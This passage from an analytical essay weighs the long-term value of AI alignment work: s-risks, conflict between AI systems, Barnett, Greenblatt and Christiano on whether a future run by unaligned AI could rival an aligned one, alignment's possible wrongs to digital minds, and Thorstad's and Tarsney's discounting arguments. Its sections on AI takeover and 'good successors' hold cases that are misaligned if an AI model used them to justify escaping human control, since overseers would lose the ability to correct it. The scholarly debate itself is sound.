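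People testing a system would probably notice a reversed goal easily, but other mistakes could be harder to spot. An AI that set out to create happy minds might have a false idea of happiness. One that learned its values from history might pick up values that people now find absurd. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain.

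As alignment research advances, near misses may become more common as complete failures turn into partial ones, then rarer as partial failures turn into successes. Nobody knows when they would be most common. Sotala and Gloor expect ordinary alignment research to reduce suffering, since most people oppose suffering. DiGiovanni is less sure. He adds that a cruel ruler could use an AI that does what its owner wants, and that people with ordinary values might spread sentient life through space without much care for its welfare. These points make the benefit of alignment work uncertain, but they don't show that it does harm, because an unaligned AI could also cause enormous suffering.

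Sotala and Gloor also recommend fail-safe measures, which limit the damage if alignment fails. Giving an AI a goal that only avoids horrors should be much easier than giving it everything humans value. Designers could add a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails a safety check. The fallback probably shouldn't be to reduce suffering, because rival AI systems could then get their way by threatening to cause it. Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI a full description of human values. An AI without information about which outcomes people would consider worse than death couldn't aim for them, even if an error reversed its goal.

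### Conflict between AI systems

DiGiovanni thinks that research on preventing conflict between AI systems is more reliably helpful and more neglected than alignment work in general. Two systems that both wanted to avoid a fight could still end up in one, for example because they had different ideas of a fair division and neither would accept less than it thought fair.

One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Its designers would train it to dislike some harmless event as much as it dislikes real harm, so a rival could threaten the harmless event and get the same response. If the rival carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. Researchers are also studying ways for AI systems to reveal information that would make a fight unnecessary. Laboratories could also agree on compatible rules for bargaining before they deploy their systems. Much of this research assumes that advanced AI systems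 will behave roughly like the rational players of game theory, which may be wrong.

### Working with people who want a large future

If one group lobbied governments to stop space exploration while another lobbied to speed it up, their efforts could cancel out. DiGiovanni argues that both would do better to compromise. Sotala and Gloor advise looking for projects that reduce the risk of either extinction or astronomical suffering without increasing the risk of the other. Preventing an AI arms race would probably reduce both risks.

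Uncertainty about ethics is another reason to work on s-risks. Moral views differ on what makes a future good, but extreme suffering is bad according to nearly all of them, so someone unsure which is right can be fairly confident that preventing it is worthwhile.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that this uncertainty is a reason to keep humanity alive, because our descendants will have time to think about ethics and decide whether suffering should come first. DiGiovanni answers that astronomical suffering is most likely in futures where people with human values have lost control, or have spread across space before reaching any agreement. Keeping humanity alive doesn't ensure that thoughtful people will be in charge. This objection is weaker against work to prevent an AI takeover, which would help keep such people in charge. A supporter of the total view and someone who puts suffering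 first could therefore fund that work together, provided some of the money goes to preventing near misses and conflict.

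## Whether a future run by unfriendly AI would be worse

On the total view, the welfare of every sentient being counts equally, whatever the being is made of. If an unfriendly superintelligence killed all 8 billion people and then filled the galaxy with happy minds of its own, total welfare over the whole future might still be as high as humans would have made it. Unlike an asteroid, an AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation behind, so anyone who accepts the astronomical-stakes argument has to consider how good that civilisation would be.

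### The gap between two futures

Call the value of a future with an aligned superintelligence *A*, and the value of a future with an unaligned (that is, unfriendly) one *U*. Work that moves a probability *p* from the unaligned future to the aligned one gains

*p* × (*A* − *U*).

Suppose that *A* is 100, an empty universe is worth 0, and some piece of work makes an unaligned future one percentage point less likely. The other values here are invented.

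| Value of the unaligned future (*U*) | Gain from the work |
|---|---|
| −50 (misery outweighs happiness) | 1.5 |
| 0 (no better than an empty universe) | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 120 | −0.2 |

Greaves and MacAskill's calculation keeps to the first two rows, because it counts only AI catastrophes at least as bad as extinction.

On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 of AI safety work does 4,000 times as much good as $100 of bednets, so bednets do more good only if the gap between *U* and *A* is less than one four-thousandth of *A*. AI safety work has a less secure lead over other ways of protecting the future. If programmes against AI risk and pandemics cost the same, the AI programme does about 22 times as much good, but that lead disappears once *U* reaches about 95.

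It matters even more whether anyone can tell which future is better. If *U* is as likely to be 120 as 80, the expected gain is zero, however many lives are at stake.

### Barnett's three perspectives

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI and its economics, is sympathetic to utilitarianism. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he points out that alignment work gives AI systems human preferences in place of other preferences. Total utilitarians want beings to be happy, or to get what they want, and give no special weight to what humans want. For them, the change is therefore neutral unless it affects how many conscious beings exist or how well they live.

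One reason to think a future run by unfriendly AI would be worse is that unaligned systems might be less likely to be conscious. Many people picture such a system as a mindless maker of paperclips. Barnett replies that a system with a strange goal could still be conscious. A person who longs for a luxury watch gets real satisfaction from buying it, and a civilisation of AI systems might get real satisfaction from making paperclips. He also doubts that their goals would be so strange, since developers will probably train both aligned and unaligned systems on large amounts of human data, and both would learn human ideas about what is valuable.

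He also doesn't think consciousness is a rare accident that only careful designers could repeat. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, not by anything unique to biology. This part of the argument is fairly strong. Whether any digital mind is sentient is a separate dispute, but if some are, alignment training seems unlikely to be the reason.

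The other reason is that some humans want the universe to contain more happy beings, so AI systems that share human preferences would sometimes act on this. Barnett finds this more plausible but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, which people are doing less and less, humans mostly create conscious beings to use them, as livestock farmers do. Some common moral views even conflict with total utilitarianism. For example, most people want to preserve wilderness, so an aligned AI might leave protected land alone where an unaligned one would build data centres that ran huge numbers of conscious minds.

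He expects people with aligned AI to use it mainly to consume more. Conscious AI workers would then exist only if they were the cheapest way to produce what people wanted. An unaligned AI would face much the same costs, so neither future would obviously create more conscious minds as workers.

Barnett then asks what two other moral perspectives imply:

| What matters most | Value of alignment work | Value of delaying AI |
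|---|---|---|
| Total welfare over the long term | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear |
| The survival of the human species | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI poses any real risk to the species |
| People alive now or in the near future | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk of extinction is below 1 in 3 |

Someone attached to the human species might delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to make human extinction one percentage point less likely. Barnett rejects this view because it favours one species as such. He thinks extinction by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, and he doesn't think this is far worse than the same billions dying of old age over several decades. But a person can disagree with him without believing that humans matter more than other beings. They may want human languages, friendships and unfinished projects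 to continue.

Alignment is clearly good for people alive today, because most people badly want to stay alive and an AI that shared their preferences would protect them. But delaying AI postpones wealth and medical progress. Barnett takes his limit of 1 in 3 from Jones's log-utility model. With stronger risk aversion, the limit is far lower unless AI also lengthens lives, which Barnett expects. He responds to readers who find longer lives speculative by arguing that extinction by AI is speculative too, and that both predictions assume very powerful AI. But a superintelligence could be powerful enough to stop ageing and still not do it. Barnett accepts that a brief pause would benefit living people if it made AI much safer.

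### Good lives made on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied to Barnett that the essay mostly focuses on the wrong source of value. He expects only a tiny fraction of future computing power to go towards economic production, and little of that to produce anything of moral importance. He thinks nearly all the value would come from people or AI systems that deliberately create good lives, because a system designed for that purpose can achieve far more with the same resources than one that creates happy minds by accident.

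Suppose an aligned civilisation spends 1% of its resources on creating good lives and 99% on production, and that production yields a ten-thousandth as much welfare per unit of resources as creating good lives does. The 1% then accounts for about 99% of all the welfare. If an unaligned AI spent everything on production, its future would be worth about a hundredth as much as the aligned civilisation's, even if all its workers were conscious and content.

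Altruists might end up with much more than their initial share. Greenblatt imagines that people who control 10% of resources want to do as much good as possible, while the rest compete for status. The status-seekers might bid for land on Earth or the most impressive stars, letting the altruists buy most of the computing power cheaply. He also expects people to think harder about their values as they become wiser and live longer.

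Barnett objected that selfish happiness counts too, since an AI that gives itself an intensely happy life does as much good as one that gives such a life to someone else. He added that if alignment makes a small human population very rich, the result could be worse than a far larger population of AI systems that each consume less. Greenblatt answered that selfish agents have little reason to create further beings, so they would use a galaxy very inefficiently. About ten billion people, however blissful, would produce little welfare compared with the 10³⁸ minds that Bostrom thought the local supercluster could support. Greenblatt also thinks that current training methods are more likely to produce AI systems that want certain outcomes in the world than ones that want pleasant experiences for themselves.

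Both sides agree that selfishness could be common in either future, but they disagree about who would be left to create good lives on purpose. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge largely on values like his own, and expects less agreement with an AI that seized power. Even an agent that also wanted to create good experiences could disagree with him about which ones are good, and by his standards it might produce a hundredth as much value with the same computer. He said that he was not giving a full case for human control and that his job might bias him.

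Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, offered a simple model in which someone with human moral concepts could hold any of a million sets of values, one of which is yours. Humans hold a thousand of them, including yours, with equal weight, and an aligned AI copies that mixture. An unaligned AI gets a random selection from the million. The aligned AI gives your values a weight of one in a thousand, while the unaligned AI gives them, on average, one in a million. This average is the same however many sets the unaligned AI gets, because a larger selection is more likely to include yours but gives it proportionally less weight.

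The factor of a thousand comes from treating the AI's values as a random draw, but Barnett expects them to resemble the human data the AI was trained on. If the unaligned AI gave half its weight to the human mixture of values and half to a random selection, your values would get about one part in two thousand. The gap would shrink to a factor of two, which still means losing half the value. Shah used the model only to show why replacing your values at random is bad when everything else is equal.

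Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make people fear the next generation, since utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago and could become rare again among humans. Shah replied that he worries about changes in values, but less about human descendants, who share much more of his background. He thinks people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and an AI might not feel these. Barnett thinks an AI probably would feel pleasure and pain, and that wanting to create many good experiences is a simple enough idea for other minds to reach.

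Barnett's case is weakest on that last point. We know that some humans want to fill the universe with good lives, because they say so and some of them give money to the cause. Nobody has comparable evidence about a superintelligence that took power against its makers' wishes. Barnett is right that this leaves room for *U* to exceed *A*, but uncertainty supports neutrality only if we are equally likely to err in either direction. With an aligned superintelligence, people could also build other kinds of minds later if they decided those would make better use of the stars, whereas a hostile takeover would be hard to undo.

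### Good successors

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked in 2018 which unaligned AI systems people should be glad to hand the universe to. He calls an AI a good successor if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is 0 and *A* is 100, a good successor has a *U* of at least 90. (*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a later analysis of his post, is partly the work of language models.)

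Christiano's guess for unaligned AI in general was much lower. He thought its flourishing might recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, and that further thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. At 25%, preventing an unaligned takeover is three quarters as valuable as it would be if *U* were zero.

Christiano distinguishes whether an AI deserves kind treatment from whether it should be in charge, two questions that sympathetic people tend to merge. An AI might deserve kind treatment because it can suffer, and still put the universe to poor use. Optimists compare AI systems to our children, but Christiano thinks it equally fair to compare them to corporations. He imagines an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space and pursues some odd goal descended from profit. He also fears that companies will make AI systems that are very good at seeming sympathetic,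 so that anyone who opposed giving them power would look like a monster.

Still, he believes that some unaligned successors would be good. His example, which he admits is implausible, is a simulated Earth that runs until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. To keep out cruel civilisations, the simulation's makers would test whether the simulated people would give up control to a decent alien civilisation rather than risk extinction. If they passed, the makers would show them the real world and hand over control. If we would want such aliens to trust us, the golden rule suggests we should be willing to trust them.

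One reader objected that people would accept these successors only because they expected them to share many human values, which would mean the successors were in effect aligned. The example does at least show that an AI could be a good successor without anyone deliberately aligning it. Christiano would still prefer an aligned AI because it keeps other options open, and he treats the search for good successors as a backup plan.

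Another reader pointed out that if humans died out, alien civilisations might later settle our region of the universe, but an expanding AI with no moral value would keep them out. In that case, human extinction in a nuclear war would be less bad than an AI takeover, and *U* would be lower than the value of extinction even if the AI caused no suffering.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024), a draft, also centers on aliens. It suggests that humanity is probably not alone, and that other beings might live in distant galaxies or other universes, run a simulation we live in, or include a god. The "cosmic host" is the being or beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. Bostrom argues that the host may have norms, and that we could have moral and practical reasons to respect them. On this view, we should build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates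 with others and doesn't insist on human preferences everywhere.

Bostrom says it is unclear whether alignment with humans would make an AI more agreeable to the host. It might, because human wants are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people would take one galaxy for certain over a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies, so an AI that served them might leave plenty for others, while unaligned AI systems may want everything they can reach. But if the host consists mainly of AI systems from failed alignment projects elsewhere, and those systems all ended up with the same goal, the host might prefer that our alignment efforts fail too. It might also be technically easier to build an AI with modest wants than one that fully shares human values.

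All this is very speculative. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would think alike. The draft also raises a problem for the total view. If each extra galaxy could hold additional happy lives, then on that view the 1% chance of a hundred galaxies is better than the certainty of anything less than one full galaxy, and equal to the certainty of exactly one. If ordinary people are content with far less than the available universe, an AI that does what they want might leave most of the stars unused, and *A* would be well below the figures in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*.

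### Whom an aligned AI would serve

Barnett had argued earlier that alignment and moral achievement are different. An aligned AI does what its user wants, and most people want things for themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019 figures, voluntary gifts and charity made up only 3.1% of American household spending. He compares aligned AI to a great increase in wealth, and notes that people today are many times richer than their ancestors but have not become saints. Developers could build AI systems that work for all sentient beings, but he doubts customers would pay for them, just as an employer is unlikely to hire someone who intends to work for humanity instead of the firm.

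Selfishness needn't make the future bad, since a rich population that spends on itself can be happy. The danger is to beings without money or power. Most people dislike animal suffering but eat meat anyway, and they might similarly tolerate the suffering of digital workers. One reader answered that selfish desires will be easy to satisfy once everyone is extremely rich, so most of the remaining resources will go to moral aims, which can always use more. Barnett doesn't think the rise in wealth so far has clearly made people more generous. Greenblatt points to the very rich, who already commit large parts of their fortunes to what they describe as altruism. Average household spending may therefore be weak evidence of how people would use a galaxy's resources, though billionaires' pledges aren't strong evidence either.

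A better method of choosing goals might help. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which a superintelligence would do what humans would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. That process might filter out selfish and careless wishes. Moret objects in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that animals and digital minds would still depend on human concern for them.

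Moret asks the reader to imagine a superintelligence that extrapolates only what men want, or only what the head of the company that built it wants. Men might give women's interests full weight after ideal reflection, but few people would accept the risk that they wouldn't if a method that included everyone was available. Moret thinks the risk is greater for other species, because people care less about beings unlike themselves, and factory farming shows how much harm they will do for a small benefit. A superintelligence that extrapolated only what humans want might, for instance, spread wildlife to other planets because humans enjoy nature, whatever the animals' lives were like.

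Moret's alternative includes the interests of all sentient beings directly. Some writers reply that such an AI would care more about animals than humans do, and that people may have no reason to build it. The proposal also requires working out what a hen, for example, would want if it knew more and thought faster. Moret claims only that there are strong reasons to include other beings, and that practical problems could outweigh those reasons. On the total view, whether to include them matters too much to treat as a refinement, because most future beings may be digital, in which case their welfare would make up most of *A*.

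### What alignment might do to AI systems

Alignment could also harm the systems being aligned. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate this with the story of Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is almost certainly conscious and has at least the abilities of a normal adult.

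The engineers trick her into believing she has escaped, to find out what she would do with real freedom. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They use fear and anxiety to stop unwanted thoughts, and they delete many copies. They keep resetting her to believe she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday, because she does office work best in that state. By the time the company releases her fully, her copies have gone through about ten billion subjective years of testing.

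Bradley and Saad identify ten possible wrongs in this treatment: creating Emma for such a purpose, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. They argue that ordinary safety methods could easily involve each of these wrongs against any system that matters morally, including successors of today's language models. Such a system might also be vulnerable to harms that humans can't imagine. They do not predict that a typical AI system will suffer all ten wrongs.

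The company could reply that Emma's life is good overall, and that it would never have created her without the testing. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay to make up for the harm, since most buyers of meat already choose the cheaper product over the one from better-treated animals. Compensation also doesn't excuse a wrong, just as having helped a colleague get a pay rise doesn't excuse punching her. And giving the final Emma a long, pleasant life doesn't benefit the earlier copies that the engineers deleted.

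The total view adds up welfare across different lives, so it disagrees with them about compensation. On this view, even ten billion years of misery in testing, equal to 100 million century-long lives, would be negligible beside 10²⁴ future lives. Such treatment could still lower *A* enormously if it became normal for digital workers for as long as civilisation lasted. People who believe it is wrong to do certain things to a person for the sake of a larger total have a more immediate objection.

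Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating such minds until someone finds an acceptable way to align them, rather than release them unaligned. If Greenblatt is right that little of the future's value would come from its workers, this delay needn't sacrifice much value in the long run. A civilisation could do its work with systems that feel nothing, and create happy minds separately for their own sake.

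### Improving the aligned future

*A* could therefore fall far short of the best possible future, and Forethought's *Better Futures* essays (2025), a series that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, make the case for improving the futures in which humanity survives. The formula from *Beyond Existential Risk* gave a catastrophe a value of zero. If an unaligned future is worth *U* instead, *P* is the probability that superintelligence is aligned, and other catastrophes are left aside, the expected value of the future is

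*P* × *A* + (1 − *P*) × *U*.

In another invented example, the best achievable future is worth 100, *A* is only 20, *U* is 10 and *P* is 80%. Making alignment one percentage point more likely adds 0.1. Raising *A* from 20 to 21 adds 0.8, as much as eight percentage points of alignment. Raising *U* from 10 to 11 adds 0.2. This kind of gain is why Greenblatt thinks it could be very valuable to influence the preferences of AI systems that might seize power, even if nobody can stop them.

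In these figures, the projects affect one another's value. If people found a way to make aligned AI serve all sentient beings, and *A* rose from 20 to 40, the gap between *A* and *U* would grow from 10 to 30, and each percentage point added to the chance of alignment would be worth three times as much. Work on making unaligned AI a better successor has the opposite effect, because a higher *U* leaves less to gain by preventing unaligned AI. The figures don't show which improvement would be easiest to achieve.

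## How far the numbers can be discounted

The values of *A* and *U* above have no units, so comparing AI safety work with bednets requires expressing them in lives. Many people distrust a number as large as Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴. Most of those lives might be digital and feel nothing, or humanity might die out long before it fills the Solar System. Both doubts are reasonable, but discounting for them can still leave a very large number.

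### Fixed discounts and growing ones

If all 10²⁴ lives would be digital, and there is a 1% chance that digital minds are sentient, the expected number of lives that matter falls to 10²². On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 of AI safety work then saves ten billion lives instead of a trillion. The same doubt divides any starting figure by 100, so 10⁴⁵ lives would become 10⁴³.

Now suppose that the chance of being able to affect *N* lives shrinks in proportion to *N*. Affecting a million times more lives is then a million times less likely, so counting more galaxies doesn't raise the expected value. Only this second kind of doubt can defeat the argument no matter how large the future might be.

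Fixed discounts can still matter when they are multiplied together. AI safety work beats bednets by a factor of 40 trillion on the main estimate, 40 million on the low one and 4,000 on the restricted one. Two independent doubts that each leave a 1% chance divide these factors by 10,000. That puts bednets ahead on the restricted estimate, but on the main one AI safety would still be 40 times ahead after six such doubts. So a critic who has already argued the total down to the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives can reverse the ranking with ordinary objections.

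### Whether digital minds would be sentient

Functionalists think that a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, on this view, is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature cry out, withdraw and avoid the same thing next time. If they are right, a program with the same organisation as a brain has the same experiences. They often imagine surgeons who replace a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The patient would behave normally throughout, and it is hard to say which chip would end the experiences.

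On biological views, sentience depends on something that living bodies do and computers don't, such as keeping themselves alive by rebuilding their tissue. Simulating a storm doesn't make a computer wet, and simulating a brain might likewise not make it feel anything. Functionalists answer that thinking is more like arithmetic, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers really adds them. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the matter, because a sentient program and an insentient one could behave identically.

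The best available forecasts are therefore expert opinion. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in early 2025. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, which is narrower than the usage here, and asked for probabilities along with written reasons. Caviola and Saad also published a separate commentary on the results. The median answers were:

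| Digital minds with subjective experience | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Are possible in principle | 90% |
| Will exist at some time | 73% |
| Will exist by 2100 | 65% |
| Will exist by 2050 | About 50% |
| Will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| Will exist before 2026 | 4.5% |

The questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*, also asked how digital minds might together come to have a significant capacity for welfare. Many respondents expected rapid growth, to a capacity that could match that of billions of humans within ten years of the first digital mind. One reason is that enough computing power to run many copies may already exist when the first one appears. *Digital Minds*, a research agenda by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, adds that electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons that a digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours, which would push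 the numbers up.

The survey covered only 67 people, and people who think digital sentience is a real prospect are more likely to study it. Nobody can check the answers either, because even though the end of 2025 has passed, there is no agreed way to tell whether the event with a 4.5% chance took place.

The argument from astronomical numbers doesn't depend on the survey being accurate. If the true probability is 1% instead of 90%, the digital part of the total shrinks by a factor of 90, and Bostrom's count of biological humans stays the same. Scepticism about digital minds also helps the case for AI safety work in one way. If no computer can feel anything, a superintelligence that killed everyone and covered the galaxy with computers would leave a future worth nothing, so *U* would be zero and Barnett's reasons for thinking it might rival *A* would no longer apply.

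### The value of one safer century

Doubts about how long humanity will last can reduce the numbers more. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Rendall points out in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that this rate implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. At the same rate, the chance of lasting the million years that Newberry assumes for an Earthbound humanity is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

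*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) works out what this means for the value of reducing risk. Thorstad accepts the total view and expected value so that his result will trouble people who hold them. His simplest model, taken from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, is as follows.

1. Humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*.
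2. It survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of all these terms times *v*, which comes to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.
3. Someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*.
4. If humanity survives the century, it gets *v* for that century and then faces the same prospects as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these are worth *v*/*r*.
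5. The gain is therefore (*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*.

With *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%, the chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth five centuries of value, so the gain is 2% of 5*v*, or a tenth of one century's value. If ten billion people live in each century, the gain equals a billion lives. Multiplying the same two percentage points by 10²⁴ lives would give 2 × 10²² lives.

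The risk *r* has dropped out of the answer because two effects cancel exactly: a higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means humanity will probably not last long enough to enjoy the benefit. If the work removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed share, a higher risk makes it less valuable. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% a century as when it is 20%. People who say the danger is enormous therefore can't assume that this strengthens the case for working to prevent it.

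Thorstad then allows for later centuries being better than this one, because their populations might be larger or people's lives might be better. The table gives the value of removing 10% of this century's risk.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| In proportion to time | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| With the square of time | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |

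A civilisation that spread through space in every direction might grow with the cube of time, but the same method puts the value of that growth at only about 60*v* when the risk is 20%. Making every century safer at once doesn't help much either. At that level of risk, cutting the risk in every century by 10% is worth five ninths of *v*, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45*v*.

The result is much less favourable to AI safety work than the original calculation, but it doesn't put bednets ahead by itself. At a constant risk of 20%, survival is worth 50 billion lives. If $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻⁵, $100 saves 0.05 of a life, twice what it saves when spent on bednets. If instead half of the 20% comes from AI and $1 billion removes 1% of that half, $100 saves five lives. AI safety keeps its lead in both cases, but the lead now depends entirely on what the money achieves,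 whereas in the original calculation it could survive almost any error.

### Whether the danger will pass

A constant 20% is a strong assumption. Many people who fear extinction this century think that humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it gets to the other side. This is the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. Thorstad agrees that it could restore astronomical value, provided the period is short and the later risk is very low. If *n* is the number of dangerous centuries and *V* the value of a future that begins after them, the gain is

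*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *V*.

The first part is always less than *v*. Nearly everything depends on the second, which shrinks with every further century that people have to get through. With *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%, the gains are:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
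| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a drop in risk and finds them all too weak. One is that humanity might become wiser, for instance by uniting its rival states. But China and India each already contain over 15% of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times as much reason to protect everyone as either has now. Another is that settling space would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000, against one in six for existential risk as a whole, and a colony on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

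Thorstad thinks the best of the three is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument that people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main worries are about new technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, though each country would rather let others pay for global safety.

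The most important reason here, which none of this addresses, is that a friendly superintelligence could end the dangerous period. Carl Shulman argued this in a 2022 comment on the EA Forum post *The discount rate is not zero*. He expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The forum's entry on the *Time of perils* repeats his list.

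In the 2022 paper, Thorstad puts this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI to settle there. He gives part of his answer in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which argues that philosophers have not adequately defended the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become far more intelligent than people. Bostrom had inferred from improvements in hardware and software that machine intelligence doubles about every 18 months. Thorstad replies that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in intelligence, so each further step seems to get harder.

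This answer is less damaging than it looks. If superintelligence never arrives, there is no unfriendly superintelligence to prevent, so the dispute about the value of preventing it ends for a different reason. If it arrives slowly, it could still end the dangerous period, only later. Shulman would have more trouble showing that anything could keep the risk low for long enough. If the risk falls to 0.01% a century but returns to 20% in one century out of every hundred, the expected future lasts about 500 centuries, not 10,000. A defender has to believe that some safeguard would never lapse, and a superintelligence is the only candidate anyone has described in detail.

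But the defender doesn't have to be sure of it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that only this century is dangerous and that the risk afterwards is one in a million per century. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk would be worth 20,000*v* if that were true, and the 1% chance of it is worth 200*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if the risk stays constant. Thorstad's result caps the value of the future only for someone who is almost certain that the danger will never pass. For everyone else it works like the doubt about sentience and takes off a few zeros. (A 1% chance isn't automatically a cautious guess, however. Few things in nature rise sharply, drop almost to nothing and then stay there for a million centuries, so even 1% needs an argument.)

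### Effects that later events erase

Humanity might last a very long time and still end up the same whatever people do now. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020), Tarsney examines the possibility that our influence on the future fades faster than the future's importance grows. He cites research in which the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance within about five years but stayed above it. Nobody has a set of forecasts for more than a century ahead. Some distant effects are easy to predict, such as where the light from a laser pointer will be in a billion years, but nobody cares about those effects.

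Tarsney models an action that makes some good state of the world more likely, such as human survival. In any later year, an event might cancel the action's effect. If people prevent a catastrophe this century and a second one kills everybody 300 years later, preventing the first one gained humanity 300 years. An event can also cancel the effect by bringing about the good state without the action's help. The longer the period, the more likely it is that one of these events happens.

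He compares a future in which humans stay on Earth and reach a steady state with one in which they settle the stars and the value of civilisation grows roughly with the cube of time. In a simplified version, if cancelling events have a yearly probability of *c*, the action's effect lasts 1/*c* years on average. If every year is equally valuable, its total value is proportional to 1/*c*, so a tenfold fall in *c* makes the action ten times as good. If value grows with the cube of time, the total is proportional to 1/*c*⁴, and the same fall makes the action 10,000 times as good.

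He finds that the case for working on the far future holds up well for someone who simply maximises expected value, even though he chose assumptions that count against it. But on some plausible views of the world, most of that expected value comes from very unlikely possibilities. For example, suppose a person is 99% sure that *c* is 1% and gives a 1% chance to its being one in a million. The action lasts about 10,000 years on average, and 99% of that average comes from the one-in-a-million possibility, which the person thinks is almost certainly false. Whether such a possibility should guide anyone's choices depends on attitudes to small probabilities.

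This problem probably affects AI safety work less than most attempts to shape the future, such as reforming a parliament, because rule by a superintelligence could last a very long time. But the benefits would last only if a friendly superintelligence held power as securely as an unfriendly one would.

### Hanson's penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a discount that grows with the number of people at stake. He was responding to a puzzle in which a stranger claims to control the fate of an unimaginable number of people and asks for money. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) quotes his suggestion that the more people a situation involves, the less likely it is that any random person can affect them all. Yudkowsky named this the leverage penalty.

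If the fate of *N* people depends on *K* of them, a randomly chosen person has a *K*/*N* chance of being one of the *K*, and each of the *K* has, on average, *N*/*K* lives depending on them. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of lives that depend on a randomly chosen person, which is one, however large *N* is. For example, if 10²⁴ people will ever live and the ten billion or so alive around now decide what happens to them, the chance of being one of the deciders is one in 100 trillion. Before looking at any evidence, then, a person should expect to have about as much influence as anyone else.

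Yudkowsky objects that the penalty can make a person ignore any evidence, however strong. In his example, a being from outside our world opens a fiery portal in the sky to prove that $5 will save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros). No experience could overcome a penalty that size, which seems wrong.

With 10²⁴ lives, the penalty is small enough for evidence to overcome. Anyone who tosses a coin 47 times and writes down the results can be confident of the sequence, even though it had less than a one in 100 trillion chance of coming up. People today have similar evidence that they live early, since they can look up the date and see that nobody has settled the nearby stars. This evidence would overcome the penalty unless a great many people in other situations would see exactly the same things and wrongly conclude that they live early.

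### The simulation argument

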